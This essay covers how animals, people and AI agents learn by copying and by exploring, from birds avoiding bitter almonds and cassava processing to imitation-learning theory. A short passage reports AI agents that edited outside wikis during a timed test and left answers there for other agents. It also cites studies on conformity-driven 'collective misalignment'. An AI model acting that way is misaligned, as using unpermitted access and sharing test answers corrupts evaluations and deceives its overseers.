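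Fifteen birds watched a video of an adult male opening a square packet, tasting the almond and vigorously wiping his beak. The other 15 saw only the packets. Each bird then entered the aviary, which held 24 packets of each kind, and stayed until it had eaten 12. A single demonstration reduced the risk to square packets by 32 percent. The birds that had seen the video continued to eat fewer bitter almonds over the next two days without seeing it again.

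Eating about a third fewer toxic packets would give only modest protection if the food were deadly. Suppose a bird without information would eat six toxic packets and an informed bird four. If each packet killed with probability 0.1, the demonstration would raise the chance of survival from 53 to 66 percent. If the probability were 0.5, the chance of survival would rise only from about 2 to 6 percent. Real birds might stop eating after their first bad experience, but they might not survive that experience if the food were deadly.

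Thorogood and colleagues also used a mathematical model to study how learning by watching affects the evolution of prey with warning colours. In the model, a predator that eats a distasteful animal learns to avoid its kind with probability p, and one that watches another predator learn this does so with probability qp. With their example values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, an observer has a 5 percent chance of learning from each observation, and about a 40 percent chance of learning from ten independent observations, without tasting the prey. Learning by watching allowed warning colours to spread from a lower starting frequency. The model doesn't show how many predators this saves, because predators in it die at the same rate whether or not they have learned.

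Hämäläinen, Mappes and colleagues (2020), in *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks*, ran a similar experiment in which blue tits and great tits watched a bird of either species. Their statistical estimates give the following reductions in the odds that a bird ate a bitter packet instead of a palatable one, compared with birds that saw no demonstrator:

| Observer | After watching its own species | After watching the other species |
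|---|---|---|
| Blue tit | 60 percent | 45 percent |
| Great tit | 27 percent | 24 percent |

The effect was larger in blue tits than in great tits, although the researchers had expected great tits to learn more. In great tits, it was not statistically significant over the whole experiment. The comparison video in both studies showed no bird, so observers might have avoided squares because another bird seemed to be competing for them. Thorogood and colleagues think learning is the more likely explanation, partly because the effect lasted for days while the birds foraged alone.

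### Learning about bitter food in a wild flock

In *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey*, Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021) studied the question in a wood near Cambridge, England. They put out pairs of feeders with almonds of two colours, one of them bitter, and used antennas to record visits by 191 tagged blue tits and great tits. Within eight days, fewer than a tenth of visits were to the bitter almonds. The researchers repeated this with three pairs of colours.

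Birds often flew off with their almonds, so nobody could record exactly what each one had seen. Instead, Hämäläinen and colleagues estimated how many bad experiences bird i had watched with the formula

O_i = Σ_j N_j a_ij,

where N_j is the number of times bird j had visited the bitter almonds and a_ij measures how often i and j fed in the same group, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). A companion that made ten such visits and had an association of 0.2 with bird i would add two to the total.

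Birds with higher totals were less likely to choose the bitter colour, even after the researchers accounted for each bird's own experience. Birds also seemed to learn more from the companions they fed with most often. This evidence is indirect, but it fits with birds learning by watching each other. Seeing others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The researchers then replaced the bitter blue almonds with palatable ones. Within nine days, birds visited the blue almonds as often as the alternative. An estimated 68 percent of the birds first retried them after learning from adults, and none did so after learning from juveniles. Companions can therefore help correct an outdated aversion, as in Norway rats. But if harmless and deadly prey look alike, a bird that sees another eat the harmless kind may then eat the deadly one.

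### Infants that hesitate to touch plants

Human infants put many things in their mouths, and some plants are poisonous. In *Thyme to touch* (2014), the psychologists Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn showed plants and other objects to infants aged 8 to 18 months. The infants took longer to reach for the plants than for the other objects. This delay gives infants more time to see what adults do and gives adults more time to intervene, but it is different from learning about a particular plant.

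Another paper by Wertz and Wynn from the same year, *Selective social learning of plant edibility in 6- and 18-month-old infants*, tested what infants learn from watching an adult eat. An adult took fruit from a plant and from a man-made object and put both in their mouth. When 18-month-olds chose between the two, they tended to pick the fruit from the plant. They showed no preference if the adult had put the fruit behind an ear instead of eating it. Measurements of how long six-month-olds looked suggested that they also connect eating with plants more than with objects.

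Infants thus seem more ready to learn that a plant is edible than that an artefact is, which is a form of preparedness. In *The seeds of social learning* (2019), Claudia Elsner and Wertz found that infants also looked at adults more often before touching plants than before touching other things. None of these experiments measured poisoning, and an infant who sees an adult eat one berry could still pick a similar but toxic one.

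### Fish taboos in Fiji

The best estimate of how much a food custom reduces poisoning comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji. Microscopic algae there produce ciguatoxins, which build up in some large reef fish as fish eat other fish. People can't taste the toxins, and cooking doesn't destroy them. Poisoning causes vomiting, diarrhoea and nerve symptoms. It rarely kills adults, but the toxins can reach a fetus through the placenta and an infant through breast milk.

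Food taboos in Fiji prohibit pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain sea animals, including sharks, barracuda and moray eels. Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, found that the taboos mostly cover the most toxic species. They estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. No controlled trial has compared women who follow the taboos with similar women who don't, so these estimates are less certain than a trial's results would be.

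Women learn the taboos mainly from older relatives and from local women respected for their knowledge. A woman would struggle to work out the same rules by trial and error, because the amount of toxin varies from fish to fish. If one meal in 100 caused poisoning, a woman who ate 30 such meals during pregnancy would have a 74 percent chance of avoiding illness, and might conclude that the taboo was pointless.

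Learning from respected people also preserves rules that have no benefit. Henrich and Henrich report some taboos that do not protect against poisoning, and suggest that the way people think about food helped them spread. Like untested fears, these taboos are hard to correct, and they can deprive pregnant women of useful protein.

### Cassava and the harm that comes late

Cassava is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide, so people have to process the roots to make them safe. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich uses the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon as an example of what social learning can achieve. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

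Henrich asks what would happen if a woman tried to find out which steps were necessary. Just boiling the roots can remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, so she would save hours of work every day and her family would seem well. The harm from smaller doses of cyanide, such as thyroid disease and nerve damage, might not appear for years, and she would have little reason to blame her new method. People who copied the whole procedure would do better than someone who tested each step for herself.

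The cassava example is weaker evidence that people don't understand what they are doing. A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting and dizziness within hours and can kill, so people could have discovered much of the process by trial and error. Growers also know a lot about the danger. Linley Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues (2004), in *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, found that farmers in Malawi could judge from taste which roots contained more of the poison. In earlier research, women there said they grew bitter varieties because thieves and animals were less likely to take them, and that they knew the roots needed processing.

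People can know that a root is poisonous without knowing how long to soak it. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) similarly found that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania understood much, but not all, of how their bows work. Social learning can protect people whose understanding is incomplete, so the cassava example still holds if the people processing it understand part of what they are doing.

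Cassava also shows how a food can spread faster than the methods that make it safe. Portuguese traders began bringing it from South America to Africa in the sixteenth century. Many African communities developed effective ways to ferment, soak or dry the roots, but cyanide poisoning remains a problem in some regions. It can cause konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens or paralyses the legs, usually after weeks of eating poorly processed roots and little protein. During a drought in 1981, an outbreak in northern Mozambique affected more than 1,100 people.

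Ignorance is only part of the explanation for konzo. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* (Banea, Poulter and Rosling, 1992) examines an area where a new road had made it easier to sell cassava in the capital. Families had soaked the roots for about three days, but some cut this to one so they could sell more, which left more cyanide compounds in the flour. Hunger during a drought can also lead people to shorten the soaking. Because the benefit is immediate and the harm comes later, others may copy the shortcut before anyone becomes ill.

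### A funeral custom that spread a fatal disease

The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning. The custom spread kuru, an incurable brain disease that causes loss of coordination and then death. Researchers have recorded more than 2,700 deaths since 1957. Most victims were women and children, who took the largest part in the feasts and were more likely to eat the brain. According to the anthropologist Shirley Lindenbaum, the Fore had adopted the custom from their northern neighbours only a few generations earlier, so social learning had spread a deadly practice.

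People at a feast could see healthy people who had eaten at earlier ones, but this was poor evidence of safety because kuru takes years, sometimes decades, to appear. *Kuru in the 21st century* (Collinge et al., 2006) describes 11 patients who fell ill at least 34 years after infection, and in some cases perhaps more than 50 years after. The Fore generally blamed sorcery for the disease. They gave up the feasts in the 1950s under pressure from the Australian authorities and missionaries, before scientists had established how kuru spread.

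## What happens when everyone copies and no one explores

The Fore kept copying a deadly custom partly because kuru took years to appear. Copying can also go wrong when harm comes quickly, if too few individuals still explore for themselves. Rogers (1988) made this argument in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an invented animal, the snerdwump.

The snerdwumps' environment is always in one of two states, and each state suits a different behaviour. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment resets, after which either state is equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, which adds b to a baseline fitness of w. But learning costs them a share c of that benefit, through lost time and energy or the risk of meeting predators, so their fitness is

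w + b(1 − c).

Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. That individual may also have been a copier, so the information can be several generations old. If a share p of the population copies, the information is t generations old with probability p^(t−1)(1 − p), and the environment has not reset since then with probability (1 − u)^t. After a reset, an old behaviour is right only half the time, and on average it adds nothing. Summing over all ages gives copiers a fitness of

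w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Rogers plots an example with w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. Individual learners always have a fitness of 1.1. A single copier among them has a fitness of 1.2, because its information is only one generation old. If 90 percent of the population copies, copiers' fitness falls to 1.02. Copiers and individual learners are equally fit when about 56 percent of the population copies, and at that point natural selection stops favouring copying. Average fitness is then 1.1, the same as before anyone copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox, because most people assume that learning from each other has made humans more successful.

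Since Rogers counts the risk of predation as part of c, the same formulas suggest what happens as exploring becomes more dangerous. With a more stable environment (u = 0.1), they give:

| Cost of exploring (c) | Copiers at equilibrium | Average fitness | Individuals with the right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 percent | 1.8 | 94 percent |
| 0.5 | 89 percent | 1.5 | 78 percent |
| 0.9 | 99 percent | 1.1 | 56 percent |

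When exploring does almost as much harm as good, nearly everyone copies, and the population does little better than it would by guessing. Copiers end up no better off than the few that still explore, so copying doesn't protect this population from the danger.

### Copiers that check what they copy

The copiers in Rogers's model keep a copied behaviour even when it doesn't work. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a learner that copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In their model this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Once common, it also resists replacement by the other strategies, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or social learning carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning.

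Suppose exploring succeeds two times in three, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten, making the old behaviour useless. In a population of individual learners, 67 percent have the right behaviour. In a population of critical learners, the average is about 95 percent, because most copy a behaviour that still works and two-thirds of the rest find the right one by exploring. Copying now raises the average because everyone is still prepared to explore.

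This solution works only if learners survive the copied behaviour long enough to reject it. Suppose that a copied choice is wrong 10 percent of the time, that a wrong choice kills half of those who make it, and that exploring kills one in five. Then 5 percent of critical learners die from a copied mistake and another 1 percent die exploring afterwards, still far fewer than the 20 percent who would die if everyone explored. But if the mistakes all come from a change in the environment every tenth generation, nobody dies in nine of the generations and 60 percent die in the tenth, a loss from which a small population might not recover.

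### A tournament of learning strategies

Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a prize of €10,000 for the best way to combine copying and exploring in a simulated world, and received 104 entries. The world had 100 possible behaviours, a few of them much more rewarding than the rest, and their payoffs changed at random. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent didn't know.
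- Observe showed the agent a behaviour that another agent was performing, and its payoff, with some errors.
- Exploit let the agent perform a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff.

Agents received a payoff only when they played Exploit, so they gave up a round's payoff whenever they learned. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round, whatever it did. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, then the best ten competed all together.

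Most earlier theory had predicted that a mixture of the two kinds of learning would win. Instead, the two best entries learned almost entirely by observing. The winner, discountmachine, also took account of how old its information was. If an agent had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour was worth w, discountmachine estimated its present value as

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. With p = 0.05 and m = 2, a behaviour worth 10 when last seen would have an estimated value of 8.2 after five rounds and 4.9 after twenty. The best strategies also did most of their learning when payoffs fell, a sign that the environment had changed.

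Observing took as long as innovating, and in the first stage 53 percent of Observe moves taught the agent no new behaviour. Observing was still worthwhile because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow the tournament's distribution and average 1, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth 2.3. A copier could benefit from its demonstrator's choice without knowing which behaviours the demonstrator had rejected. When the researchers removed this filtering by demonstrators, social learning performed poorly. A version of discountmachine that could only innovate came last among the ten finalists.

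When Rendell and colleagues gave each finalist a population to itself, the strategies that had done well in the tournament tended to have lower average payoffs than the others. The heaviest copiers had depended on discoveries by agents with other strategies. Copying errors also helped them, because a failed attempt to copy sometimes gave an agent a new behaviour. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) later reported that heavier copying went with lower average payoffs once these errors were removed. Populations that copied more also knew more behaviours but used fewer of them.

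The tournament had no lethal options, and Innovate was safe. The filtering that made copying so effective would not remove a behaviour that has a high payoff but occasionally kills. If the behaviour with the highest payoff killed 1 percent of the agents that performed it in each round, the other 99 percent would keep demonstrating it.

### Language models that can watch each other

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, adapted the tournament to large language models. In each of 100 rounds, ten agents running the same model chose among 25 options with fixed average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at one other agent's choice and earnings from the previous round. Observing didn't take up a round, but thinking about whom to observe and what to choose used up tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each agent had 4,096 tokens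 per round and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

To check that copying could help, the researchers first tested a simple algorithm that favours options with high estimated payoffs but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. A social version, which used the same rule to decide whom to observe, earned about 26 more units of reward over 100 rounds than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner.

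The three language models showed no clear benefit:

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could observe | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5 percent | −30 percent |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0 percent | −42 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7 percent | −52 percent |

Only GPT-OSS's fall in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two models earned about as much as before but tended to spend more tokens. When Qwen's agents could observe, they also ran out of tokens more often and completed a choice in 81 percent of rounds, compared with 98 percent when they could not.

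GPT-OSS did worst even though its agents copied good options. In 93 percent of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare, the copied option had a higher average payoff than the best one the agent had found on its own. But the agents soon converged on a few options and stopped trying the others.

Copying can benefit each copier but leave the group worse off. Suppose payoffs again average 1 and follow the tournament's distribution. If ten agents each test a different option, the best of the ten is worth 2.9 on average. If only three agents test options and the other seven copy the best one found, that option is worth 1.8 on average. Each copier still does better than the 1 it could expect from testing an option itself, so no agent has an immediate reason to explore.

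The researchers tried to correct both problems. Reserving half of the tokens for the final choice helped Qwen's agents finish their turns. In another test, they blocked observation in a random 15 percent of turns and made the agent choose something it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's agents then used a wider range of options. However, with either change, agents that could observe others still did not reliably outperform solo agents under the same rules. The models apparently also had trouble weighing what they saw against what they had found themselves. All three models are small, and more capable ones may do better.

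In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised their own instructions for a set of tasks and could copy each other's. Jha and colleagues traced each final set of instructions back to the first revision it came from. When GPT-OSS-120B agents worked alone, the five sets came from 4.8 separate first revisions on average. When they could copy, all five came from one. For a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the number fell from 5 to 2.3. Copying let GPT-OSS's agents use about a third fewer tokens for learning, but with neither model were the agents that could copy clearly more accurate than solo agents that had used the same number of learning tokens.

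Copying worked better when others had time to discover something first. The final accuracy of GLM's agents was 2.4 percentage points higher when they had to spread four observations over the whole experiment than when they had to make all four in the first ten rounds. Agents that observed early more often copied instructions that nobody had improved yet.

### AI agents that copied each other on a wiki

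AI agents have also copied each other without anyone planning it. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions about public statistics when some of them found they could edit a few small German wikis. They began leaving questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test. Each agent worked for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, but its notes stayed on the wiki.

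In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the complete record of edits to study how the agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their notes. In all three cases, an agent's chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, for example, about a fifth of the agents choosing among the recently edited pages wrote on it. The 1,201 usernames contained only 256 different words and abbreviations, such as "Helper" and "Scout", used 4,128 times in total. When one wording was more common on the page in front of an agent and another was more common in recent edits elsewhere, the agent followed the page 72 percent of the time.

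For wording, the researchers describe the chance that an agent uses form A rather than form B as

a + (1 − a − b)r,

where r is A's share of the examples in view, a is the chance of writing A when every example is B, and b is the chance of writing B when every example is A. The sum a + b measures how much the agents follow their own habits. It averaged 0.28 for matters such as capital letters and 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki.

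If new examples fully replace the old ones ten times, unusual capitalization keeps about 4 percent of its initial lead (0.72^10 ≈ 0.04), and an invented term keeps about 39 percent (0.91^10 ≈ 0.39). De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population without access to the models. The record doesn't show what each agent read, and the analysis covers pages, names and wording, not whether agents copied wrong answers.

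These agents copied roughly in proportion to what they saw, so they were not conformists in the strict sense used for the vervet monkeys. De Marzo and colleagues also cite laboratory studies from 2025 and 2026 in which conformity led groups of AI agents into states that each agent would have rejected on its own. Two of the studies call this "collective misalignment".

Conformity can sustain a harmful majority that proportional copying would gradually eliminate. Suppose that agents would choose a harmful option 10 percent of the time on their own, and that they rely on others for 80 percent of their decisions. If they copy each option in proportion to how common it is, a share r of harmful choices in the group becomes 0.8r + 0.02 among newcomers, so a group that starts with 60 percent harmful choices gradually returns to 10 percent. If they instead copy the majority, newcomers to that group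 choose the harmful option 82 percent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the harmful majority persists. When three agents choose independently at the start, about 3 percent of groups will have a harmful majority. Everyone who joins such a group later will probably make the harmful choice too, although nine in ten would have avoided it alone.

### People who learn from an AI that learns from people

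Rogers's paradox may also apply to people who use AI. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone, copy another person or ask an AI. Learning alone carried a small penalty and often failed, while asking the AI carried no penalty. But at each step, the AI's accuracy only matched the share of people who had the right behaviour. The right behaviour improved survival and occasionally changed, with the same probabilities as in Deffner and McElreath's example.

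At equilibrium, 58 percent of people had the right behaviour, the same as when everyone learned alone. Making the AI easier to learn from or more reliable than other people didn't change this. Withholding the AI whenever it was likely to do worse than individual learning didn't change it either, although people then relied on the AI much less. That share rose when people checked the AI's answer and learned for themselves if it was wrong, as Enquist's critical learners do, but it rose less when the world changed very rapidly.

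In another version, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so ten uses left about a third of the original chance (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Even with checking, the average was then lower than when using the AI didn't harm people's skills, because those who rejected a wrong answer were less able to find the right one. When people could also learn from each other, though with a larger penalty than for using the AI, the population gradually shifted away from the AI and kept a high average.

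An AI that explores for itself could add new information. Collins and colleagues found that the population benefited substantially if such an AI learned with little effort and was usually right. If it learned with little effort but was often wrong, the population did worse unless people checked its answers. In the model, people can always recognise a wrong answer and survive long enough to replace it, but that assumption would fail if acting on the answer could kill them.

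### One mistake with many copies

Copied choices are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose one option in ten is dangerous, and an agent that examines an option always approves a safe one but approves a dangerous one 20 percent of the time. If five agents examine an option independently and all approve it, the chance that it is dangerous is about 1 in 28,000. If only one agent examines it and the other four copy its approval, the chance is about 1 in 46. An observer who sees only the five approvals can't tell these cases apart.

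The results of copied choices can still be informative. Even if five animals eat a food only because another animal did, each one that survives is separate evidence that the food doesn't contain a fast-acting poison. An observer that sees them eat but doesn't see whether they survive doesn't get that evidence.

Copying also makes everyone vulnerable to the same mistake. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that the risks of interacting AI agents include spreading errors and failures caused by uniformity, though theirs is a position paper, not an experiment.

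The earlier example of a strong poison, in which one food in ten is toxic and a toxic food kills 90 percent of the animals that eat it, shows how large such a failure could be. If 100 animals each try a different new food, about nine die on average. If one animal tries a food and the other 99 eat it only if the first survives, the average falls to about one death. But most of that average comes from the 1 percent chance that the food is toxic and the first animal survives it anyway, in which case about 89 of the others die.

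If the rest wait until a second animal has eaten the food and survived, the chance of this disaster falls to 0.1 percent and the average number of deaths to about 0.2. The second animal takes a risk of about 1 percent, while those that wait for it face a risk of about 0.1 percent. Each animal would therefore prefer to wait, but if they all do, none will test the food a second time.

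## AI agents that imitate an expert

An animal that waits for others to test a food depends on somebody else taking the risk. AI developers can often use a person who already does the task safely, and record what that person does. Training an agent to reproduce an expert's actions is known as imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, has three steps:

1. An expert performs the task many times, while the developers record each situation and the action the expert took in it.
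2. A learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the situation.
3. The agent follows that policy.

An agent trained by behavior cloning needs no reward signal and does no exploring of its own. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this often makes training much more stable. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call the method foundational for large-scale robot control. Language models learn to predict the next word of human text in essentially the same way.

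Cloning an expert can protect an agent in the same way that eating what survivors have eaten protects Norway rats. If the expert never drives off a cliff, an agent that does only what the expert did won't either. But unlike a rat, which can leave an unfamiliar food alone, a cloned policy produces an action in every situation, including ones the expert never met.

### How one error leads to others

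The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grips an object slightly askew. Its camera then shows a view that appears in none of the recordings of the expert, so its next action is closer to a guess. A bad guess takes the robot further from anything the expert demonstrated.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to imitate a person steering a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. The policy kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it learned from. The person's laps were all similar, so they contained few examples of steering back from the edge. The researchers also trained a policy to play *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. This policy often got stuck right up against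 obstacles.

Recordings of an expert, like the breath of a healthy rat, show what somebody did safely but seldom what would have been fatal. A very good expert makes this gap worse, because it rarely gets into trouble and so rarely shows how to get out.

A classical result limits how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy differs from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The policy's expected total penalty is then at most T²ε higher than the expert's. The bound grows with the square of T because the first error can happen at any of the T steps and can affect up to T steps.

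Ross and colleagues reduced this growth with DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner ends up with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches, it does worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over right after it.

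The table uses ε = 1/10,000 and u = 5. The third column gives the expected number of bad steps for a policy that never recovers from its first error.

| Steps in the task | Limit for cloning (T²ε) | Cloning with no recovery | Limit with labels on the learner's situations (uTε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 48 | 0.5 |

When a task becomes ten times longer, the limit on errors rises about a hundredfold for cloning but only tenfold for DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches. This comparison slightly favors DAgger because it assumes an error rate of 1/10,000 for both methods, and that rate may be harder to reach in the messier situations a learner creates than in the expert's own.

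In the racing game, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of labelling. Earlier falls did no lasting harm because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track each time. If a fall is a trap, meaning that not even the expert can recover from it, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to T²ε. The learner also has to get into dangerous situations before anyone can label them, so imitation of this kind still requires the individual exploration it was supposed to replace.

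### Why a longer task need not be harder

For more than a decade, researchers considered the quadratic growth a basic weakness of cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the growth depends on how the policy learns and what it can represent.

Their analysis looks at whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a run by the imitator is identical to a run by the expert until the first action on which they differ. The chance that they differ somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. Whatever happens after that point, the imitator can lose at most R, the full range of total reward. Suppose the imitator learns from n complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did. With probability 1 − δ, its expected loss compared with the expert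 is then at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of policies it has to choose from. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percent of R.

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. But if each step carries its own reward, R grows with the number of steps, so the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically. By the same reasoning, even if every departure from the expert led to a fatal trap, the imitator in this example would die in at most about 1.4 percent more runs than the expert.

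In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. The older bound is still correct, but it applies to a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues calculate how much error can remain after a certain number of complete demonstrations.

Their guarantee requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly. The most favourable version also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as most modern systems do. An exact match is hard to achieve when the expert is a person, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that without one, the error again grows with the length of the task. Researchers who train language models to use websites still cite the quadratic argument, as in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026).

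Foster and colleagues also proved that labeling the learner's own situations can't improve on cloning in general, if labels are counted in whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single situations instead. Its method picks one situation at random from each of the learner's runs and asks the expert to label only that one. In several simulated robot tasks, the method did at least as well as cloning while using half as many labels. Its proven advantage depends on mistakes being correctable with little loss of reward, and disappears if one wrong action can forfeit the whole reward.

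### Robots that can never match the expert exactly

An agent with only a few buttons to choose from can match the expert's choice exactly, but a robot arm choosing from a continuous range of movements will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that when actions are continuous, the error of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with the number of steps. At 10 percent growth per step, an error of one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

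An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die out if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations alone. Corrections that steady one system upset the other, so a learner that imitates the expert's corrections may make things worse. It could keep either system stable by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid the exponential growth.

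Behavior cloning works much better if the demonstrations cover a wide range of situations, so it can help to have the expert deviate from the ideal path on purpose. Another method is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once before its next observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both.

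More data of the usual kind may not help at all. Park and Levine built simulated robot tasks with an endless supply of new demonstrations that imitated the narrow range of movements in human demonstrations. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. Park and Levine doubt the obvious explanation, which is that errors accumulate when a policy chooses each action separately. They cite another 2026 study in which policies that chose each action separately, but from a slightly outdated observation, did as well as policies that committed to several actions at a time, despite having as many chances to make an error as ordinary one-action policies.

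### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Nearly all theory of imitation learning assumes that the learner can start again. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) compare this assumption to giving a driver a new car after every crash. They designed an imitator that learns without restarts and can always ask the demonstrator to take over.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

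1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator act.

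Suppose a driving agent has two models left in its top set:

| | Brake | Steer left | Accelerate | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| What the imitator does | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

An imitator that averaged two equally likely models of the demonstrator would accelerate 5 percent of the time. A cautious imitator never accelerates on its own initiative, because one of the plausible models rules it out. Like rats, it has a way to hold back from the unfamiliar, which ordinary cloning lacks.

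Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model of the demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior probability. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this probability is at least 99 percent. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would certainly not take.

They also proved that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this. It would ask 1 percent of the time by step 10,000 but never stop asking.

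Their main result applies to events that are unlikely, but not impossible, when the demonstrator acts. As such an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator also falls towards zero. The result covers harms of any size, whereas most earlier guarantees assume a maximum loss.

However, the limit falls extremely slowly. With two possible actions, the values of w and α above and a life of only 100 steps, it is useless unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than a million zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the proof protects against things the demonstrator would never do, but hardly at all against things it would do once in a billion times.

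The method may work much better than the proofs guarantee. In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy travel clients, choosing four features at random with probabilities that suit each client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't fit. The imitator had about half a million possible models. Over 20 trials, the imitator asked for help with an average of 487 of the roughly 12,300 client requests per trial, or about 4 percent, and no client quit.

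Like Foster and colleagues' result, the guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. A sensible α also depends on w, which nobody knows in advance. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model, and if it is too small, the imitator asks far too often. The imitator also learns the demonstrator's mistakes, so one that imitated the Fore mourners would have joined the feasts.

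### Stopping when the surroundings have changed

An agent that imitates an expert can't always ask the expert for help in an unfamiliar situation. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) let the agent stop instead. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and is caught in a blizzard. An ordinary imitator might attempt a normal turn and crash, while theirs should pull over.

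The learner has full recordings from the familiar environment, but its data from the new one shows only the situations an expert passed through, not the expert's actions, much like dashcam footage. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops the first time that policy disagrees with any of a small set of others that fit equally well.

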